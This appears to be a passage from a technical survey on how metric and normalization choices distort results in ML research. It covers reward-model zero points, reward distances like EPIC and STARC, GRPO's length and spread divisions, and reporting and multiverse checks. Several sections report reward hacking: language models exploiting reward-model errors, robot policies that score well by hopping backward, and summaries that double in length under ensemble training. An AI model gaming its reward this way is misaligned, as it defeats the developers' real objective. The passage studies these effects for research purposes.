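Researchers in robotics still use EPIC. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to score rewards learned from demonstrations, and *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to score rewards computed by vision-language models. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains a reward to minimize the EPIC distance, so the training objective depends on which transitions are chosen to compute it.

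For language models, the closest application is by Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*. They tried to recover the reward behind a model trained to avoid toxic text, and compared the recovered reward with the known one using a measure called STARC. Because they treated each prompt and answer as a single step, potential shaping along a path plays no role, and most of the procedure for removing it is unnecessary.

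They could make the comparison because they had chosen a public toxicity classifier as the true reward. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends these distances particularly for datasets that contain ground-truth rewards. Nobody has such a reward for human preferences in general. Gleave and colleagues suggested using a stand-in trained on a large set of human data, but the distance would then measure agreement with the stand-in.

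Even a hand-written reference reward can be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied rewards that language models write as code for simulated robots. In the walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped backward or rocked in place scored about as well. A learned reward at distance zero from such a reference would have the same flaw.

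Ignoring scale is also a mistake for the usual way of training language models on human feedback. As *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out, the standard objective is the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(reward / β)

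Suppose two answers start equally likely, have rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 1. Training to the optimum gives the better answer a probability of 73%. Adding 3 to both rewards doesn't change that probability, but multiplying them by 10 raises it to 99.995%. EPIC, DARD and STARC all treat R and 10R as the same reward, although training on them here produces very different models.

The size of reward differences also affects the speed of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can train a language model less well than a less accurate one, if its scores for the language model's answers vary too little. The same reward model is always optimal if developers only use it to pick the best of several answers. So whether two language-model rewards count as the same depends on how developers will use them.

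## Reward scores in language-model training: missing zero points and division by length

To train a language model on human preferences, developers usually collect comparisons. A person reads two answers to a prompt and picks the better one, and a reward model learns to give that answer the higher score. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into a prediction:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

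Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers and r is the score. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. If we add any amount C(x) that depends only on the prompt, it cancels:

[r(x, y₁) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + C(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The comparisons therefore can't determine C(x), so the zero point of the scores is undefined and can differ from prompt to prompt. This doesn't affect how developers rank answers to one prompt, but it matters when they average or compare scores across prompts.

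Suppose one team tests policy A on one prompt and another team tests policy B on a different prompt. Each team centers its scores by subtracting the average score of some reference answers to its prompt.

| | Raw score | Average of reference answers | Centered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, prompt 1 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Policy B, prompt 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Centering turns A's 3-point lead into a 3-point lead for B. A reward model that scored every answer to prompt 1 six points lower would make the same predictions, and B would then lead without centering. The centered scores don't show that B is better either, because the reference answers to prompt 2 may be easier to beat. If both policies answer both prompts, the offsets add the same amount to each policy's average, so the comparison is sound.

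Comparisons between reward models also depend on scale. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports an average occupational bias of 26.975 points for one reward model and 0.002 for another, and warns that this gap comes from the models' different scales. It calls the scale arbitrary, which is too strong for pure Bradley-Terry models, whose score differences are log odds. But reward models trained with different objectives don't share that unit.

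### Setting the zero

A language model in training tends to exploit errors in its reward model, a behavior called reward hacking. One remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models so that one model's error counts for less. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that an ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model.

Because reward scores have no defined zero point, combining scores from different models can give arbitrary results. Suppose one reward model scores answers A and B at 2 and 0, and a second scores them at 0 and 1. A cautious developer who takes the lower score for each answer gets a tie at 0. Adding 10 to both of the first model's scores makes B win, and adding 10 to both of the second model's scores makes A win, although neither change affects either model's predictions. Averaging the two models' scores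 favors A by half a point in every case.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pointed out this problem and added a small penalty to the training of each reward model:

η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one and η a small positive number. The penalty pulls the average score of each pair toward zero, so it works much like per-prompt centering. (The published formula adds the penalty to a quantity that training maximizes, which would push the scores away from zero. The plus sign is probably a misprint.)

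On a summarization task, Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of many candidate summaries. Summaries picked by a five-model ensemble beat the original language model's 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those picked by a single reward model. The ensemble didn't eliminate reward hacking, because its members shared some of the same errors. For example, summaries were twice as long after training against the ensemble. The paper states how the zero was set, but its main results include no ensemble trained without the penalty, so they don't show how much the penalty helped. Simply averaging the scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and it doesn't need a common zero to rank answers to one prompt.

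Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, did vary the zero. They replaced the reward with

log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

where r_ref(x) is the score of an answer that counts as good enough. For harmlessness, they used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the scores of the original model's own answers to the prompt. The transformed reward flattens out above the reference, so training concentrates on poor answers. Suppose that one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. With the raw reward and a penalty weight of 1, training makes the second answer 10 times as likely relative to the first. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01.

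They also tested the two steps separately on the helpfulness task and found that only the combination helped. Subtracting the reference alone made no difference, as theory predicts, because a prompt-level offset doesn't change the best policy under the standard objective. Applying the log-sigmoid alone made the results worse, because it treats a score of zero as "good enough" on every prompt, even though zero means something different on each.

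### What centering throws away

The offsets can be informative even though the comparisons don't determine them. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied the use of reward scores to select training data from many prompts at once. They took 378 prompts with four human-rated answers each and kept the 30% of answers with the highest reward scores. With six reward models, the selected answers had average helpfulness ratings between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

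They then subtracted the average score of 12 reference answers to the same prompt from each answer's score. This left every within-prompt ranking unchanged but lowered the quality of the selected answers for all six reward models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. The selection now included fewer answers to prompts with good candidates and more answers to prompts with poor ones. Quality fell when they kept anywhere from 10% to 70% of the answers, but the size of the drop depended on which model had written the reference answers.

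Three of the reward models were trained on preference pairs, which do not determine the offset, and three on ratings, which do. The pair-trained models lost between 0.15 and 0.33 points and the rating-trained models between 0.07 and 0.15, so the offsets of the pair-trained models were at least as useful. This is probably because a reward model applies what it has learned about good answers to every prompt, so its scores are higher on prompts where all the candidate answers are good.

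Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained reward models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. For the larger of two model sizes, leaving out the average slightly improved within-prompt accuracy (from 75.3% to 76.1%), but the selected data was rated 0.118 points lower. A penalty like the one Eisenstein and colleagues used may therefore help an ensemble but hurt data selection. A preliminary test found no difference between language models fine-tuned on centered and uncentered selections, so the practical benefit of the better selection is unproven.

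### Does an accurate reward model train a better language model?

Most benchmarks avoid the missing zero by comparing only answers to the same prompt. They report accuracy, the share of comparisons that a reward model gets right. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well accuracy predicts results in use. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers, their benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

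The benchmark predicted training results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with each of 17 reward models, using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. Low scores predicted poor results to some extent, but reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. When the reward model and the language model were built from different base models, training often failed to improve the language model, even if the reward model had a top score.

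Scores that vary too little, as mentioned in the previous section, may explain part of the gap. Across six reward models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, the variance of the scores correlated with the early gain in true reward at 0.83, while accuracy on the language model's own answers correlated with it at −0.28. One of the six was built to be perfectly accurate with very little variance, so the negative correlation partly reflects the experiment's design. The comparison also depends on a normalization, which the paper discloses. Multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies their variance by 100, so the researchers first put all the reward models on the same scale.

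Later studies found that a reward model's accuracy predicts training results better on some benchmarks than on others. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in training results across 17 reward models, while accuracy on another, CARE, explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation with training results of 0.37 for plain accuracy and 0.95 for a score that also checks the reward model's written reasons. But the accuracies in that test all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) scored reward models by how much their ranking mistakes harm training. This score usually predicted results better than plain accuracy, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

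### GRPO's two divisions

Training algorithms normalize rewards too. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1-Zero, has the language model write a group of G answers to each question. In mathematics, a program typically gives each answer a reward R of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO centers the rewards within the group and divides them by their standard deviation, which gives each answer's advantage:

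Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Training then maximizes, apart from a limit on the size of each update,

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ Aᵢ ρᵢₜ

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i and ρᵢₜ is the new probability of its token t divided by the old one. The centering removes any prompt-level offset. The two divisions, by the spread of the rewards and by the length of the answer, are the contested steps.

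If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, a group with two of each has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. If the wrong answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens, dividing by length gives them penalties of 1/100 and 1/1,000 per token. A model that can't find the right answer can therefore reduce its penalty per token by writing more. For right answers the incentive is reversed, because shorter ones get a larger reward per token.

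In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO, which removes both divisions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with each method. In both runs, answers at first grew longer as the reward rose. After the reward leveled off, answers kept growing with GRPO but largely stopped growing with Dr. GRPO. On five benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate.

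GRPO's published formula shows both divisions, one by the answer's length and one by the spread of the reward scores. Liu and colleagues varied them only together, so their experiment can't separate the effects. The length division is the obvious cause of longer wrong answers, but dividing by the spread may contribute, because it gives extra weight to very hard questions, which tend to need long answers.

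They also found that all five popular open-source PPO implementations they checked divide by length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the step over from pretraining, where every text block has the same length and the division is harmless. Two of these codebases belonged to projects that had reproduced the growth in R1-Zero's answer length with PPO, so those reproductions also had the bias.

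### Growing answers and learned deliberation

Many researchers interpreted the growing length of R1-Zero's answers as a sign that it had learned to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may explain some of the growth. They also found phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" in the answers of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, so R1-Zero's training did not create this behavior. On nearly half of the questions they examined, R1-Zero's answers with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it. This last result is weak evidence, since it implies that reflective answers were more accurate on the other half.

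The Dr. GRPO paper's data suggest that dividing by length doesn't fully explain why answers grew longer. Between the base model and R1-Zero, the average wrong answer grew from 1,039 to 8,206 characters, but the average right answer also grew about eightfold, from 621 to 4,965. Division by length alone should have made right answers shorter. The comparison is imperfect because R1-Zero solved harder questions than the base model did, and training that lengthens wrong answers could also lengthen right ones. Still, answers from models trained with Dr. GRPO also grew at first, although that method doesn't reward length.

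Some models also do better when they have room for longer answers. Liu and colleagues report average scores on five mathematics benchmarks with two limits on answer length:

| Model | Limit of 3,000 tokens | Limit of 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 22.0 | 41.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28.5 | 54.7 |
| OpenReasoner-Zero-7B | 43.0 | 45.9 |
| Oat-Zero-7B, trained with Dr. GRPO | 51.4 | – |

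The first three models learned to write long answers, and a short limit cuts off some of those answers before they are finished. The table therefore shows that these models need room for long answers, but not that a model trained to write short ones would do worse. Oat-Zero-7B came within 3.3 points of the best score under the shorter limit, though it also had different training data.

Later work supports the claim about wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) derived the same bias and found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used wrong answers as well as right ones. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrote much longer wrong answers than right ones under GRPO. Hard questions can also cause such a gap, so the gap alone doesn't prove the bias.

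The bias doesn't undermine every result obtained with GRPO. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right answers with training on wrong ones, then repeated the experiments with Liu and colleagues' variant and found the same trends.

DAPO, another training recipe, divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead. If the four answers in the example total 2,000 tokens, every token in both wrong answers gets the same penalty, 1/2,000. Length still has some effect, because each token in a group of long answers gets less weight than each token in a group of short ones. *λ-GRPO* (2025) calls such rules heuristic and proposes learning the weights during training.

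### Dividing by the spread

Dividing by the standard deviation changes what training maximizes. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the standard deviation in a large group is √(p(1 − p)). Without the division, GRPO maximizes the average of p over the questions, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows. With it, GRPO maximizes the average of

2 arcsin √p

according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. An improvement of one percentage point therefore counts five times as much on a nearly hopeless or nearly solved question as on an even one. Liu and colleagues call this a bias, but a developer could also want it.

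There are practical arguments for keeping the division. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge (2026) argues that the division adapts the size of the training steps to each question. It improved results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the normalization schemes Ge compared were statistically indistinguishable at 7 billion parameters. The division also rescales reward-model scores that are too close together, which should speed up training.

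Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards can make training fail when a model has several goals. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Over five runs, GRPO averaged 30.2% accuracy and produced the correct format in 76.3% of cases. Without the division, accuracy was 29.3%, but the format was never correct. Normalizing the two rewards separately gave the best results on both.

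*AlphaBet* (2026) trains models to forecast events, rewarding them with a scoring rule under which reporting an honest probability earns the most on average. It found that keeping the division made the probabilities too extreme but didn't significantly change the accuracy of the most likely answer. This held for both scoring rules tested.

Suppose, for example, that an event occurs 80% of the time, the model's two answers are 75% and 85%, and the reward is minus the squared error. The 85% forecast scores 0.04 higher when the event occurs, and the 75% forecast scores 0.16 higher when it doesn't. Over ten cases, each forecast's advantages add up to 0.32, so training doesn't push the model away from 80%. Dividing by the spread of the two rewards makes every advantage the same size. The 85% forecast scores higher in eight of the ten cases, so training then pushes the model toward overconfidence.

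The division also matters when the reward for one answer depends on the other answers, as with a bonus for diversity. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculated that the division moves the point where training settles by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Trained models with nine billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the predicted values. The researchers left the division out of their main experiments.

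On ordinary mathematics problems, the effect of normalization on accuracy can be too small to detect. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed the normalization steps one at a time in a one-billion-parameter model. Removing both divisions gave accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% with two random seeds, compared with 52.6% for the standard method. This difference is about as large as the one between the seeds, and the runs lasted only 80 training steps.

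## Reporting rules and robustness checks that would have caught these errors

Nobody appears to have counted how often alignment papers fail to report their choice of metric or normalization. Brain-imaging researchers have counted such omissions in their own field. Their data resemble a network's activations because each input produces thousands of measurements, which go through many processing steps before anyone compares them.

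### How often papers leave choices out

Joshua Carp examined 179 methodological decisions in a random sample of 241 articles from 2007 to 2011 that used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. He found 207 different combinations of techniques, nearly one per article (Jarrett, 2012, *Most brain imaging papers fail to provide enough methodological detail*). Only 21.6% of the articles gave their criteria for discarding data because of head movement. Of the 59% that formally corrected for running many statistical tests at once, nearly a third didn't say which correction they used. Carp blamed the norms of the field, not dishonesty.

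Guidelines for reporting fMRI studies had existed since 2008. *The Reporting of Observational Clinical Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies* checked 100 articles from 2010 and 2011 against 83 items adapted from those guidelines, and the median article reported 51% of them. There is no matching count from before 2008, so the guidelines may have improved reporting, but they didn't make it complete.

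*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020) tested how much analysis choices matter by giving 70 teams the same scans of 108 people and the same nine yes-or-no hypotheses. No two teams analyzed the data the same way. On average across the hypotheses, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority (the maximum possible is 50%). The published shares of teams giving each answer imply that two random teams would disagree on about 30% of the hypotheses.

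*The Failure of Blobology* argues that requiring yes-or-no answers creates some of this disagreement. This is partly right, since teams with highly correlated brain maps still gave different answers. But when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one threshold and one definition of each brain region to every team's map, the answers varied about as much as before. Agreement may be higher in other fields. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a similar study of 38 analyses using a different imaging method, at least 80% of teams agreed on five of seven group-level hypotheses.

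The counts in machine learning are less complete. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 25 years of papers but could not analyze the effect of preprocessing, because most papers didn't describe it in enough detail. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) found missing implementation details in its survey of how researchers score generated text. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) specifies a broader audit of how papers report metrics, but nobody has carried it out yet.

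Reporting habits can change, though. In research on graph-structured data, the share of papers that report standard deviations rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there since, according to *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026).

### Settings strings

Machine translation has a practical remedy for the same problem. The field's standard score, BLEU, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. The score depends on how the software splits text into words and whether it treats "The" and "the" as the same word.

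Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one system's translations in 12 language directions with several common ways of splitting the text. The highest and lowest scores differed by about 1.0 point on average and by 1.8 points in the worst case, which is more than many papers report as progress. Post also couldn't determine which settings four of seven influential papers had used.

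Post's program, sacreBLEU, splits the text itself and prints a line of short codes that authors can copy into their papers. In Post's example, `c.mixed` means the score is case-sensitive, `l.en-de` means it covers English to German, and `#.1` means it uses one reference translation. The line also gives the smoothing method, the test set, the rules for splitting words and the program version. The number of references matters because using two instead of one raised an English-Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25. The test set entry matters because the 2014 English-German set exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many researchers didn't know this.

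If every paper used the same settings, much of the shift in scores would be common to all systems and would not change their ranking. The ranking can change when researchers compute their own score one way and copy a competitor's score that was computed another way. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 papers and found that nearly 40% of those from 2019 and 2020 relied on copied scores. Not all of these papers used sacreBLEU. In one of their tests, different text processing raised the BLEU score of the same Chinese-English translations from 36.6 to 39.5. For comparison, the top two systems by BLEU in a Japanese-English competition were 1.1 points apart.

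BERTScore, which compares two texts using the cosines between their token vectors, has a similar string. It lists the model, the layer, the software version, any extra weight for rare words, and whether the program rescaled the score against a baseline from unrelated sentences. Scores from anisotropic models need this correction.

For similarity measures, Cloos and colleagues propose names such as `cka-kernel_linear-hsic_gretton-score`, with one part for each of the three ways in which versions of CKA differ. In their tests on 100 pairs of synthetic datasets, CKA implementations with the same name always gave the same score. But the name describes only what happens inside the function, not which layer the vectors came from, how a researcher averaged them or which inputs were left out.

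Conference checklists are more general still. The one for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has a question about whether the paper specifies the training and test details needed to understand the results, such as data splits, hyperparameters and the optimizer. The Responsible NLP checklist, for language processing conferences, has a more specific question about whether authors who used existing packages for preprocessing, normalization or evaluation reported the settings. Someone who subtracts a mean in one line of their own code hasn't used a package, so they could answer truthfully without mentioning the subtraction.

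### A short declaration for representation studies

Eight entries would cover most of the choices in studies that compare representations. The table gives these entries for the vowel study by Khaous and Wisniewski. The last column shows whether researchers only stated a choice or also varied it.

| Entry | Vowel study | Alternative tried |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: which mean they subtracted | None stated for the model vectors | No |
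| Scaling | Vowel map: perceptual frequency scale, then standardized within each language. Model vectors: none stated | Only for the map |
| Pooling: how many vectors become one | Average over each vowel sound, then over each category (for the map, the median over each category) | Median on both sides |
| Measure | RSA with cosine distance for models, Euclidean distance for the map and rank correlation | CKA, Procrustes, other distances |
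| Items | All 5 to 28 vowel categories in each of 15 languages | Random subsets, merged categories, minimum lengths |
| Zero point | Median score of nine untrained networks | No |
| Aggregation | Best layer for each language, then the median over languages | Same relative depth for all models |
| Code version | Listed, but uncertain for six of 11 downloaded models | – |

Few studies document their choices this thoroughly, but the form still shows gaps, such as the untested centering of the model vectors. The computer stored two versions of each of the six uncertain models, and the program didn't record which one it used.

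The scaling entry also needs more detail than "standardized". In the tests with random vowel subsets, the researchers standardized the map on each subset separately. Standardizing it once on all the vowels raised the measured effect of vowel choice from 10.7% to 12.7% of their scale.

Studies of circuits should report, for example, the replacement value for ablations, and studies that compute a reward distance should report the discount and the distribution of transitions.

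### Checks against a known answer

Shuffling the pairs takes the least compute of any check for a score computed on matched inputs, such as images and their captions, because the researcher can reuse the stored vectors instead of running the models again. It exposes both a missing centering step and a bias from vector width. If a shared offset pushes uncentered CKA to 0.9999, the shuffled scores are about as high, and the apparent similarity disappears when they are used as the baseline.

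As Gröger and colleagues state explicitly, the check requires that any pairing be as likely as any other if the two systems are unrelated. Successive video frames violate this condition because neighboring frames resemble each other in almost any system. Shuffling them one by one makes chance agreement look rarer than it is, so researchers should shuffle whole videos instead. Shuffling also doesn't show whether a relationship is the one of interest, since two models that share only broad categories pass the check easily.

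An untrained network with the same design shows how much of a score comes from the architecture and the processing. Running the inputs through it takes some computing time but no training. Khaous and Wisniewski used three designs with three random seeds each. The same check would have helped with archetypal SAEs, because comparing their dictionaries before training would have shown perfect agreement. However, a trained network may have distortions that its untrained copy lacks, such as an offset that grows during training.

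Nonsense categories serve the same purpose for studies of concepts. The researcher keeps the categories' sizes and overlaps but fills them with random words. This takes minutes with working code, and critics used it to show that right angles between concepts didn't depend on meaning. The check won't catch a bad grouping of meaningful words, such as a category that combines mammals and tools.

Researchers can also test a measure on synthetic data for which they know the right answer. Cloos and colleagues compared a random dataset with increasingly noisy copies of itself, so a sound measure should start at its maximum and fall as the noise increases. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* instead adjusts a synthetic dataset until it scores highly against brain recordings, so researchers can see which features raise the score. Synthetic data are easy to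 generate, but they can differ from real data in ways that affect the result. Mitra and Kumar's random vectors had a much smaller offset than real models do, which exaggerated the effect of text length.

### Second measures, code and preregistration

A second measure helps only if it is insensitive to different things than the first. Linear CKA and RSA are closely related, so agreement between them is weak evidence. Klabunde and colleagues note that measures also differ in how much weight they give to close neighbors compared with the overall arrangement, which suggests that pairing a measure that emphasizes one with a measure that emphasizes the other would be more useful.

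In the translation tests by Marie and colleagues, different processing raised a Japanese-English system's BLEU score from 25.5 to 27.8. Its score on chrF, which compares sequences of characters instead of words, rose only from 0.536 to 0.541. When one measure changes a lot and the other hardly changes, that is a good reason to check the processing. But a second measure can't reveal a problem with the test items, because both measures use the same items.

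A reader can check a paper against its code by finding the line that implements each entry of the declaration. When the paper omits a step, *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends trying at least two defensible versions of that step and reporting the difference in results. This requires only re-evaluation, not retraining. *Reliable Benchmarking* also warns that a step can barely change the overall score while substantially shifting the results for individual classes.

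Many researchers don't release their code, which limits these checks. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025) found working links to code or models in only eight of 101 papers on recognizing emotions. Released code may also differ from the code that produced the results, so the missing centering step in the archetypal SAE notebook proves less than its critics first concluded.

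Changing each setting and confirming that the result changes is a better check than reading the code or relying on passing tests. Khaous and Wisniewski found a switch for the pooling method in their own program that read its value from a file nothing ever wrote to, so changing the setting did nothing even though the code looked correct. Their automated test suite also passed because it contained no tests.

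Preregistration takes some planning time and makes it harder to pick a favorable metric afterwards, but it doesn't show what results other choices would give. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) compares the choices to a decision tree and points out that a preregistered conclusion still covers only one leaf. The 70 brain-imaging teams disagreed even though they all had their hypotheses in advance.

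### Multiverse analysis

Researchers can see directly how other choices would have changed a result by running a multiverse analysis, in which they list the defensible options for each choice, run every combination and report all the results. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) traces the method to psychology, where Steegen and colleagues applied it to preprocessing, and extends it to model evaluation. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) used it to repeat a comparison of training algorithms and found that claims about which one is better depend heavily on the learning rate.

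The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a study asks whether model A is more similar to a reference model than model B is, with three options for each of four choices:

- origin: no centering, the mean of the test inputs, or the mean of a larger collection
- pooling: the average token, the last token, or a weighted average
- layer: the middle one, the last one, or the best match
- measure: RSA with cosine distance, RSA with Euclidean distance, or linear CKA

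That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 analyses. At one minute each on stored vectors, they take less than an hour and a half. If each one required three hours of training, they would take about ten days. Eight choices with three options each would give 6,561 analyses, but a random sample of 200 is enough to estimate the share of them that give a particular result to within about seven percentage points.

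Varying one choice at a time takes only nine analyses in this example, the original plus two alternatives for each of the four choices, but it misses interactions between choices. When Khaous and Wisniewski tested whether RSA and CKA respond differently to the number of vowels, they varied the distance together with two other settings. Changing the distance reversed the answer in four of five combinations, and not always in the same direction.

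The natural summary is the share of analyses in which the sign reverses, putting B ahead of A. Suppose this happens in all nine analyses that use cosine distance without centering, and in no others. The share is then 9 of 81, or 11%. But the choice of origin doesn't affect Euclidean distances or CKA, so many of the 81 analyses are duplicates. Only 45 are distinct, which makes the share 9 of 45, or 20%. If the researcher considers uncentered cosines indefensible and removes them, the share is zero.

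A share of reversals is therefore not the probability that a conclusion is wrong. It's useful only alongside the list of options and a breakdown by choice, which in this example would point to the missing centering step. Counting clear reversals separately from results near zero also helps. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* does this for 71 teams. A quarter of their estimates were significantly negative, 16.9% significantly positive, and a little over half not significantly different from zero.

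Repeating an analysis even once with the most likely alternative metric or normalization is worthwhile, and some recent papers already do so. *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space* (Toro-Hernández, Vieira Filho and Cabral-Carvalho, 2026) studies how far people jump in meaning from one word to the next, partly to distinguish patients with brain diseases from healthy people. It repeats the analysis after ZCA whitening and reports only minor differences. Adler and colleagues center the vectors before computing any metric, and also analyze the few directions that still dominate afterwards. Leaving out those directions improved their method's predictions.

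### Which check exposes which case

The table pairs each case with a check that exposes the problem and one that would have missed it.

| Case | Exposed by | Missed by |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between archetypal SAEs | Untrained network: the dictionaries agree before training | Second measure |
| Text length and averaged vectors | Synthetic data: random vectors show which texts the cosine favors | Comparing paper with code, since the averaging is stated |
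| Right angles between related concepts | Nonsense categories | Preregistration: the prediction would have come true |
| Gaussian lengths of CLIP embeddings | Synthetic data: vectors that aren't Gaussian pass the same test | Multiverse analysis over encoders |
| Convergence of large models measured by CKA | Shuffled pairings | Second measure with the same width bias |
| Speech models and vowels | Multiverse analysis over sets of vowels | Second measure |
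| The 87% score of the name circuit | Multiverse analysis over ablations | Preregistration of one ablation |
| EPIC distances between rewards | Synthetic data: rewards that differ only on impossible moves | Comparing paper with code |
| Long wrong answers under GRPO | Multiverse analysis: training with and without each division | Comparing paper with code, since the formula shows both divisions |

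Comparing the paper with the code catches the fewest errors in this table because the papers stated most of these choices openly. It did reveal the mismatch over centering in the archetypal SAE study and the division by length in five PPO programs, which readers could not have found from the text alone.

The right check is easier to choose once the error is known. A researcher who doesn't yet know what is wrong could start with checks that use shuffled pairings and synthetic data, which usually need no new training, and run a full multiverse analysis only for the most important conclusion.

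### Objections

Multiverse analysis assumes that every option is legitimate. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* states this assumption, which is often false. In the study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, seven teams produced brain maps that were nearly the opposite of most others for two hypotheses. Four of the seven had used statistical models that failed to separate the effect being tested from general brain activity. Counting those four as reasonable alternatives makes the data look more ambiguous than they are.

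Researchers can reduce this problem by justifying each choice before they see the results. Sometimes outside evidence favors one option. For example, Klabunde and colleagues cite work in which standardizing a language model's vectors brought the cosines between words closer to human judgments of similarity. That is a good reason to standardize when the goal is to match those judgments, but not necessarily when the goal is to learn what the model computes.

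Researchers also choose the null baseline. For the claim that language models give similar answers, they have used three: answers to different requests, answers to the same request with different ideas, and answers from different people. Comparing against each one measures something different. Shuffling the pairings would have produced the first baseline, which has by far the lowest cosine similarity and so makes the models look most alike. A paper should therefore state what its baseline holds fixed, and preferably report a second baseline that holds more fixed.

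Finally, a fully disclosed measure can still be the wrong one. Marie and colleagues re-scored a Japanese-English competition and printed the complete sacreBLEU settings. BLEU put one system first by a statistically significant 1.1 points, but chrF and the human judges put a different system first.
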